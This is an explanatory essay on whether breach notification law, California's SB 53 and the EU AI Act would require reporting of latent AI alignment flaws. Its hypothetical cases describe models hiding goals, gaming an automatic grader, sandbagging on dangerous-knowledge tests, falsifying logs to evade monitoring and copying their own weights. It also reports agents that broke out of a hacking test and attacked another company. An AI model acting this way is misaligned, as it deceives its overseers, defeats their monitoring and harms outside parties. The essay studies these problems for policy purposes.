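# Whether breach notification mandates can surface AI alignment flaws that cause no visible incident

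## Breach notification laws and latent alignment flaws

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell affected people, or a public authority, when someone has accessed or taken protected data without permission. California passed the first such law in 2002, many other American states copied it, and since 2018 the European Union has imposed its own version on organisations that handle personal data. Legislators have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest AI models, and the EU's general AI law, the AI Act, both require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities.

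A data breach is an event, such as someone copying a file, and it often leaves traces that somebody eventually finds. Some flaws that worry AI researchers involve no event. For example, a model may do useful work for months despite having acquired a goal its developer never intended. Whether a duty modelled on breach notification can reveal such a flaw depends first on how breach notification works.

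### From California's statute to the 72-hour rule

In the spring of 2002, a hacker broke into a California state payroll system. It held the Social Security numbers of 265,000 state employees, including Governor Gray Davis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyber Crime Fighters Escape Funding Cut*. Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2003) reported that the state took a month to notice the breach and another two weeks to tell its employees.

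California's notification bill was introduced on February 12, 2002, according to Open States, a site that tracks legislation. This theft became public in May, though Washington Technology presented the law as a response to it. The theft may well have shaped the final text, because the Assembly amended the bill six times between June and August.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) took effect on July 1, 2003. It covers state agencies and anyone who does business in California and keeps personal information on computers. It defines personal information narrowly, as a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or an account or card number with the code that opens the account. A breach is the "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of such information. Once an organisation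 discovers or is told of a breach, it must notify every Californian whose unencrypted data an unauthorised person took or is reasonably believed to have taken. It may delay notice while it determines the scope of the breach, or while notice would hamper a criminal investigation. Injured customers can sue.

The California legislature wanted victims to be notified quickly. Its findings cite the 1,932 identity theft cases that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department received in 2000, more than double the year before, and the attorney general's view that victims must act quickly to limit the damage. The notice is meant for a person who can act on it, for example by freezing a credit file. If a flaw has not yet hurt anybody, there is no such person to notify.

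In *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, Skinner argued that the first state breach notification law was not yet a suitable template for national legislation. Many other states later modeled their own laws on it, according to The IT Law Wiki.

The 2002 act set no fixed deadline. It required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", which companies interpreted loosely. In roughly the first half of 2025, the state attorney general received notices of more than 240 breaches that each affected over 500 residents. Many arrived more than a year after an outsider first accessed the data, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446* (2025), an analysis of a bill to set a deadline. The bill passed, and since January 1, 2026 companies have had 30 calendar days to give notice, as Data Protection Report's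 *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025) explains.

The 30 days run from discovery, though, so the deadline shortens only the delay between finding a breach and telling people about it. The committee's figure of a year or more also includes the time between the breach and its discovery. Blue Shield of California, a health insurer the committee used as an example, had been mistakenly sending members' health information to Google for three years when the leak came to light, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have exposed it sooner.

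Europe's general breach notification law came later and is broader. Before 2018, EU breach duties applied to telecoms providers and, in some member states, to other organisations; the 1995 Data Protection Directive contained none. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced that directive, defines a breach to include the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data as well as unauthorised disclosure or access. Under Article 33, an organisation must notify the national authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. Failure to notify can bring a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover.

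The 72 hours begin when a company becomes "aware" of a breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the regulation, takes this to mean a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company with only a suspicion may investigate for a short time before the 72 hours begin. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) point out that the regulation also requires measures to establish immediately whether a breach has taken place, so that the company becomes aware in good time. If the company is slow to investigate and a breach turns out to have occurred, the authority can treat the delay as a failure to notify. SB 1386 contains no comparable duty to look for breaches.

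The European rule may soon loosen. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that would extend the notification deadline from 72 hours to 96 and require notice only for breaches likely to result in a high risk. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

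### From flaw to notice

A flaw in a computer system leads to a customer notice only if someone exploits it, the exploitation leaves traces, the company or an outsider detects them, a legal duty to notify arises, and the company complies.

The California committee also describes the attack on Change Healthcare, an American health-payments company. A single password protected one of the company's systems, with no second check on who was logging in. Californian law separately requires reasonable security, and such a weakness can fall short of that standard. But a company may break the security rule for years without owing anyone a breach notice. Notification became an issue when ransomware attackers used the weakness and affected over 100 million people.

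Ransomware attackers announce the attack because they want money. Quieter intruders still tend to leave traces, such as log entries or unusual network traffic. In the California payroll case, investigators followed a trail and found that the intruder had reached nearly every state computer through a server known as "Godzilla" and had also broken into systems in 156 countries.

A company can detect a breach through software that analyses its logs, or hear of it from someone with no connection to its security team. The EDPB's examples include a stranger who reports receiving a customer's data by accident, a person who gets a fraudulent email containing genuine details of their account, and a criminal who demands a ransom. A company that does little to monitor its own systems can still learn of a breach this way. It then has to tell someone with the authority to act, which is why the EDPB wants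 detected breaches reported to the appropriate level of management. After that, the company applies the legal test and, if the breach meets it, sends the notice. Economists have measured how much these notices change in practice.

Breach notification laws apply when a breach occurs. A flaw is relevant as the explanation for a breach, so a flaw that nobody has exploited triggers no notification deadline, however serious it is and however well the company understands it.

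Google's handling of a bug in Google+, its former social network, shows that a company can know about a flaw and not disclose it. In March 2018, an internal privacy audit called Project Strobe found the bug in an API, which outside programs use to request data. Fortune (2018) reported that the bug could have let developers read the profile data of 496,951 users who had shared it only with friends. Google didn't tell users until October, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story. The Journal reported that executives had decided against notifying users partly because they feared attention from regulators (IT World Canada, *Google bug exposed user data, company held back notifying people*).

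In its account of the decision, Google said it had found no evidence that any developer knew of the bug or had misused any profile. But it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it could not confirm which users the bug had affected, and up to 438 applications might have used the interface. Google's failure to find misuse is therefore rather weak evidence that none occurred. Still, on Google's account there was a flaw but no known acquisition of data, and California's definition of a breach requires acquisition. The press also had trouble with the vocabulary. Fortune first called the affair a "data breach", then added an editor's note about having done so.

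### Flaws in a model's goals and candour

The Google+ bug was in code that an engineer could read and correct. Flaws in an AI model are harder to locate. A modern model is a very large set of numbers, which its developer adjusts by training until the outputs score well on examples. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can yet confidently work it out by inspecting the numbers. Alignment is the degree to which the model's goals and conduct match what its developer intends. A model has a goal in this sense if its outputs steer toward the same result across many situations, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness.

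A model has a latent alignment flaw when its goals or candour differ from what its developer intended, but the difference has not yet caused a visible incident.

One latent alignment flaw is a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal when people ask about it or test for it. For example, suppose a company that wants working software trains a coding assistant on scores from an automatic grader. Training might produce a model that aims for whatever the grader rewards, including code that passes the grader's checks but fails later. The model might also deny this aim when a user asks. For most requests, code that works also scores well, so ordinary use may not expose the flaw for a long time.

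A model can lack candour by withholding knowledge. Before release, a developer may question a model to find out whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The test measures the model's answers, which can fall short of what it is able to produce. Researchers call strategic underperformance on a test sandbagging, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is part of the experimental literature on it. Developers can look for sandbagging by training the model a little further on good answers to similar questions. If its score then rises by more than so little training could plausibly explain, the model probably had the knowledge already.

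Both problems get worse with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Tests tend to differ from real work in small ways, such as files that are too tidy or a temptation that is too convenient. If a model behaves well whenever it picks up such signs, the developer will learn little from its clean record about how it behaves elsewhere. An alignment audit is a systematic search for hidden objectives and other unintended behaviour. Auditors may question the model, go through its training data or examine its internal computations, and they have to allow for the chance that the model is treating the audit itself as a test.

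Companies often learn of a data breach from outsiders, such as a stranger who receives a misdirected file or a criminal who sends an extortion demand. With a latent alignment flaw, the model itself would act, without an attacker needing to exploit the flaw. Until it does, outsiders have nothing to find.

### Two questions and five cases

For any such flaw, it helps to ask whether an event has occurred and whether the developer has evidence of the flaw. An event here is something the model has done outside a test, even if it hurt no one. Evidence is a test result, record or observation that someone at the company has recognised as pointing to the flaw, so an unread log file does not count.

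The answers can combine in four ways, and the five hypothetical cases below cover all of them. In cases 3 and 4, "internal use" means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before public release.

| Case | Has an event occurred? | Does the developer hold evidence? | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An audit before release finds a concealed goal | No | Yes | Exploitation |
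| 2. Further training reveals dangerous knowledge that the model had withheld on a test | No | Yes | Exploitation |
| 3. A model in internal use falsifies a log and an engineer notices | Yes | Yes | Legal duty, unless a statute covers the act |
| 4. A model in internal use falsifies a log and nobody notices | Yes | No | Detection |
| 5. A concealed goal exists that no test has found | No | No | Exploitation, traces and detection |

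In Case 1, as with the Google+ bug, the company looked for flaws, found one and knows roughly what it is. The model has not acted on its goal outside the audit, so a notification duty triggered by a breach does not apply.

In case 2 the developer also has a test result that it now has reason to think is wrong, and it may have already relied on that result when deciding how to guard the model. The table counts the withholding as no event because it happened within a test and nothing outside the test followed from it, though one could argue that misleading the testers was itself an event. A jump in the score after more training suggests that the model had the knowledge all along, but it does not prove that the model withheld it strategically, because the original questions may have been badly worded.

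Like a data breach, Case 3 involves a flaw, an act, a trace and a witness, but no outsider has taken any data and perhaps nobody has been harmed. Whether it must be reported depends on what the statute lists as reportable, and AI laws differ on this. A report also requires the engineer to tell someone with the authority to file it.

Case 4 differs from case 3 only in that nobody noticed. The model has acted, and its action may have damaged the record that would have revealed it. When a burglar wipes the security footage, the owner usually still notices that something is gone, but in case 4 nothing is missing. A notification duty that begins with discovery doesn't start until someone finds the breach, which took a month in the payroll hack and three years at Blue Shield, and may never happen.

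In Case 5, the model has a concealed goal, but the company's test results are clean and it has no incidents on file, just as if the goal didn't exist. An executive could truthfully sign a statement that the company knows of no such goal.

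## What California's SB 53 makes reportable

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a latent alignment flaw only if it fits the Act's definition of a critical safety incident. Some further duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

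Few companies meet these tests. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law research group LawAI, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Larger training runs have probably added others since.

### Three kinds of harm and one of deception

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

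1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions that the Act spells out.

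The first three categories require a report only after harm has occurred. Stolen weights are the closest match to a data breach, but under California's 2002 law the theft alone is enough to require notice. Under the first category, a thief could copy an entire frontier model without triggering a report unless somebody got hurt. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

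A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The Act excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

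How much harm the second category requires is open to interpretation. Suppose a model's cyberattack could have caused a billion dollars of damage but caused ten million. Arguably, a catastrophic risk materialised and did harm, though Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, seem to read the category as requiring the full 50 casualties or billion dollars. Both readings require some harm, and a latent flaw hasn't caused any.

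### The deception clause

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is hurt. An incident must meet all five of its elements.

The model must use "deceptive techniques", not merely have a concealed goal. The Act does not define the term. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to establish in an AI agent, since the same steps can look like concealment or like an attempt to finish the task by any available means.

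The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, so lying to a customer doesn't qualify. Misleading an outside laboratory hired to test the model might not qualify either, unless the laboratory counts as acting for the developer.

The deception must be aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. Falsifying an activity log clearly qualifies. Faking a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is harder to classify, because the test measures the model rather than restraining it. But the Act requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds and choose safeguards based on test results. A model that fakes a low score may avoid those safeguards, which is a fair argument for treating the test as part of the controls.

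A model's deception is reportable only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers often build tests to elicit deception, and without this exemption they might have to report every test that succeeded, which could discourage them from running any.

Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. The Act gives no baseline for the increase, and someone has to connect a model's deception inside a company to a future incident with more than 50 casualties. They also object that a company often can't tell whether an event indicates greater risk until it has gathered the information that a report is supposed to supply.

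The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation by building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". A latent flaw is hard to classify this way, because a developer may have demonstrated the flaw in the laboratory while any harm from it remains hypothetical.

### The five cases under the Act

The audit in case 1 is a search for concealed goals, so any attempt by the model to hide one from the auditors probably falls within the exemption. If the auditors found the goal by examining the model's internal computations, the model may not have deceived anyone at that point. But if the model had denied the goal in routine conversations with the developer's staff over the preceding months, those denials happened outside the audit and might count as deception aimed at monitoring. The developer would still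 have to decide whether the denials demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk, and they probably wouldn't for a coding assistant that writes whatever scores well with an automatic grader.

Case 2, the withheld knowledge, is the hardest to decide. The test's designers wanted the model to show what it knew. They did not design the test to elicit withholding, so on a literal reading the exemption doesn't apply. Arnold and Llerena read the clause this way in discussing the OpenAI agents that broke out of a hacking test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking ability, so in their view the agents' conduct arguably fell outside the exemption.

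The literal reading of the exemption is better supported than a looser one, under which anything a model does during a test is exempt. The legislature could have exempted all evaluations but exempted only one kind, and it added an instruction to construe the Act liberally in line with its purposes. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gave the looser version when it described the reportable incidents as ones that happen "outside of an evaluation", without the qualifying words.

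Even on the literal reading, the developer has other grounds for not reporting. It could blame the low score on badly worded questions, argue that a knowledge test is not a control, or say that the risk never rose because it caught the problem before release. On the other side, the ability to help someone make a pathogen leads directly to one of the catastrophes the Act lists, and a developer that trusted the false score would have put too few safeguards on the model. A cautious company would report, though one that preferred not to could probably defend that choice.

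In case 3, if the falsified log was used to monitor the model, the first four elements are fairly easy to meet, and the outcome depends on the fifth. A model that altered the log to hide a failed software test hasn't obviously made a catastrophe more likely, but one that was hiding an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server may have. Early signs suggest that the state's threshold for reporting is high. In August 2026, an official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported.

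Case 4 is the same except that nobody noticed the falsification. If it meets all five elements, a critical safety incident has occurred, but the developer has broken no reporting rule because its deadline has not started. In case 5, the model has not acted on its concealed goal, so there is no incident to discover.

### Fifteen days from discovery

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

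Unlike European data protection law, SB 53's reporting clause imposes no duty to search for incidents. The nearest equivalent in SB 53 is the published framework, in which a large developer must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must then follow that description, but it chooses the method and can choose a modest one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employee escalation, user feedback and notification from regulators or the press among the ways the company may learn of an incident. OpenAI staff then investigate and determine whether any law requires a report.

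That last step can take time, and the Act does not specify what a company must know to have discovered an incident. Suppose an engineer finds an altered log on a Monday and lawyers spend six weeks debating whether the alteration demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. If finding the altered log counts as discovery, the company has missed its deadline by a month. If discovery means recognising that the event meets all five elements, a slow analysis postpones the deadline, and an inconclusive one may postpone it indefinitely. The Act allows a developer to amend its report as it learns more, which suggests that the legislature expected early reports to be incomplete.

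The initial report can be brief. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

### What the other channels could reveal

The Act provides other routes by which someone outside a company might learn of a flaw.

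| Channel | Who uses it | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other parts of government; exempt from public records requests |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Emergency Services staff who need to know; exempt from public records requests |
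| Transparency report | Frontier developers | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, apart from redactions |
| Whistleblower report | Employees, voluntarily | At any time | The attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company; exempt from public records requests |

The internal-use summaries seem most promising for latent flaws, because they require neither an incident nor a release. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and its framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An honest summary could therefore include the concealed goal in case 1 or the withheld knowledge in case 2, if the company used the model internally and judged the flaw relevant to catastrophic risk.

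A company could also leave the flaw out of its summary. The Act sets no minimum content for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. The framework limits this somewhat, since the developer must carry out whatever assessments it has promised. OpenAI's promise is rather guarded, since its risk process applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to models in internal use, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight mechanisms.

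If a summary did describe a hidden objective, few people would read it. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to the Assembly committee. The final Act expressly allows the state to share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause does not mention internal-use summaries. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymised report, which covers only critical safety incidents.

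Transparency reports reach a far larger audience. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A smaller frontier developer need only publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Either may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why. Case 2 could well appear in a large developer's report, since any assessment of catastrophic risk should include a test of weapons knowledge. A concealed goal with no evident link to mass casualties could go unmentioned. A company that finds something alarming and shelves the model need not publish a report, because the requirement applies only when a model is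 released.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. In case 2, the developer may have announced that its model lacked dangerous knowledge, and the exception would protect that announcement if the company had good reason to trust the test. Repeating the claim after further training showed otherwise would be risky, but the ban doesn't expressly require the company to correct the original announcement. In case 5, a denial would be honest and therefore lawful.

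### The Midas Project's complaints

A large developer that breaks its own framework, publishes a false statement or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

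The first accusation of a violation came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

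Those were safeguards against latent alignment flaws, so the dispute is relevant here. But the allegation was that precautions were missing, and nobody claimed to know that GPT-5.3-Codex had a hidden flaw.

In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, sets risk tiers from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It described its separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit the regulations. The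 Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

The framework's wording gives some support to both sides. It commits OpenAI to documenting the results of its risk assessments in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires, which supports the complaint. However, it describes using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It does not explicitly commit OpenAI to publishing a tier for every model.

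Publishing the tiers would give readers some information about a model's candour, because a model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. But the tier measures what a model can do, and two models in the same tier could have quite different goals. The Midas Project could make both complaints because it could compare public promises with public releases. It could not have made such a complaint about a test result that OpenAI kept private.

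### Whistleblowers need no incident

The whistleblower provisions come closest to an evidence trigger, a condition that information about a serious risk can meet before anything has happened. They protect employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and who report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. A researcher who found the withheld pathogen knowledge in case 2 and watched the company ignore it could plausibly use this protection. The researcher in case 1 would find it harder to use, because they know that the goal exists but may have little idea what it would lead to.

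An employee has a right to tell the attorney general about such a danger, but the developer can lawfully keep quiet about it. As LawAI observes, SB 53 does not require developers to report these dangers to the Office of Emergency Services.

The protection for reporting dangers covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose the Act uses a wider definition of those incidents, which includes property damage from stolen weights and extends to models below the computing threshold. Depending on how broadly the provision is read, it could protect only a safety team or anyone who works on information security. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but a model's concealed goal is not in itself a violation.

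The amendments that narrowed the bill removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Winshell (2025) criticised these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* for limiting who is eligible. The exclusion matters for latent flaws because developers often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models, so contractors are well placed to find such flaws. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, though an employee who sues can also win damages.

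Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. In the altered-log case, the engineer could use this channel to bypass a manager who doesn't want to know about the problem. The engineer needs only a good-faith belief to use it. But LawAI notes that a retaliation claim under SB 53 requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard.

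### New York, Illinois and the prospect of amendment

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups all three as laws built around published safety frameworks. Under the shared definition, the five cases should have the same results in each state, including the same dispute over whether a knowledge test falls within the exemption, so a developer with a defensible reason not to report in California could also use it in New York and Illinois.

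California does not appear to have changed its definition of a critical safety incident since September 2026. On November 18, Governor Newsom released recommendations that include expanding safety incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but these are proposals. His office had earlier told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer and recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. It does not require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

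## What the EU AI Act makes reportable

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to report to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c) covers companies that supply general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A latent flaw in a frontier model would normally fall under Article 55, but both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, which requires harm.

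Article 73's start date is unclear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave it as August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for those systems, so the postponement may not cover it. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

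### Harm by a direct or indirect route

Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

1. A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
2. Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption.
3. Someone infringes obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights.
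4. Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

A latent flaw fits the first half of this definition well. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts as a malfunction any function of an AI system that does not perform as intended, and lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. A coding assistant that aims for the grader's approval instead of working software arguably malfunctions whenever it does this. But the draft also notes that the Act does not require reporting of ordinary incidents, so the malfunction has to lead to one of the four results.

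The word "indirectly" allows for a longer chain of causes. The draft's test is whether the harm would have happened without the malfunction. In one of its examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the reading, and the patient is harmed by the wrong treatment. The draft also cites wider wording in the NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law under which an incident can be significant if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption. Article 3(49) has no such wording, which makes it a harm trigger.

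The third result is the most relevant to hidden flaws, because a company can infringe people's rights without anyone noticing. If a hiring system rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the applicants may never find out why. A company that discovered the pattern might have to report it even if nobody had complained. The draft limits this category to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. The Commission took comments on the draft until November 7, 2025, and the final wording may differ. A concealed goal that has not yet changed how a model treats people does not infringe anyone's rights.

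### Systems, models and tests before release

Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, but Article 55 regulates models. A system is the product someone builds around a model, with an interface and perhaps tools. On a literal reading, a model that misbehaves on its developer's servers before anyone builds a product around it can't cause a serious incident, because no AI system is involved.

There are reasonable arguments that the reporting duty covers models as well as systems. A model running in a test with instructions and access to software is arguably already a system. The Act's introductory text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, also describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law without creating duties, but this one suggests that the legislators meant to cover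 models, including those still in development. The recital still requires that the model cause a serious incident, so covering models would make more events reportable but would not reach latent flaws.

A second dispute is over whether the Act covers tests before release. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it covers the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations during hacking tests, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have complained that the rules leave out the testing phase. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards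 if a provider experiences "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market", The New Indian Express reported in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

On Regnier's reading, an attack on another company could count, but a concealed goal that auditors find in a contained test probably would not, because it has had no effect on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

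### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves the details to the AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025), whose safety and security chapter describes one way of complying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that X has signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta has not signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories are presumed to comply with the Act, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

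Unlike SB 53's reporting clause, the Code requires companies to look for incidents. Signatories must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. They must also consider methods such as monitoring a model's hidden chain of thought, the working text that some models produce before answering. Such monitoring might expose a hidden objective, but the other methods mostly find things that somebody outside the company has already seen.

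Under the Code, signatories should also record relevant information before an incident occurs, because it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of one. They must keep this information for at least five years, whereas Google kept its Google+ logs for two weeks. But the Code doesn't specify which logs they must collect.

The deadline for a first report depends on what the model's involvement led to and is counted from the day the company becomes aware of that involvement.

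| Result | Deadline | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

A reasonable likelihood that a company's model caused the harm is enough, even if the company isn't certain. But the harm must already have happened, so a suspicion that a model might cause harm next year doesn't start any deadline.

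The five-day category most resembles a breach notification law. The Code defines exfiltration as an unauthorised person or the model itself accessing the model's weights in secure storage or transferring them out. Unlike SB 53, the Code does not require that anyone be hurt for exfiltration to be reportable.

The legal basis for this category is weak, though. Under the AI Office's Code, the Act's definition prevails for any term that Article 3 of the Act defines. Article 3 defines "serious incident" by four results, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of them. A company whose model had quietly copied its own weights could therefore argue that no serious incident had occurred. The AI Office might reply that the copying was serious harm to property, but the draft guidance on Article 73 gives that argument limited support. Under the guidance, serious damage depends on whether the property can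 still serve its purpose, and a copied model works as well as before. A signatory would still have to explain to its regulator why it had ignored a deadline it had agreed to.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss alone does not start a reporting deadline. Data on near misses belongs in a company's later reports on a serious incident if the company found a pattern connected to that incident.

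The Commission's reporting form follows the same design. The Commission published it on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists nine kinds of information to report, including the start and end dates, the resulting harm and the victims. A company that had found only a concealed goal would have little to write in those fields. The form states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which the firm compares to the approach of European data breach law.

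### The five cases as incidents

In case 1, where an audit finds a concealed goal before release, none of the listed results has occurred, so the developer owes no incident report. Nor is a report due in case 2, where a model withheld dangerous knowledge on a test. SB 53 leaves deception undefined, while the Code's definition expressly includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. But companies use that definition to assess risk, and it doesn't affect what counts as an incident.

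European and Californian rules differ most on Case 3, in which an engineer notices that a model in internal use has falsified a log, because the EU has no equivalent of SB 53's deception clause. The developer has nothing to report if the falsified log hid a failed software test, but the five-day deadline could apply if it hid that the model had reached its own weights in secure storage. If the company's security blocked an attempt to reach the weights, that would be a near miss at most.

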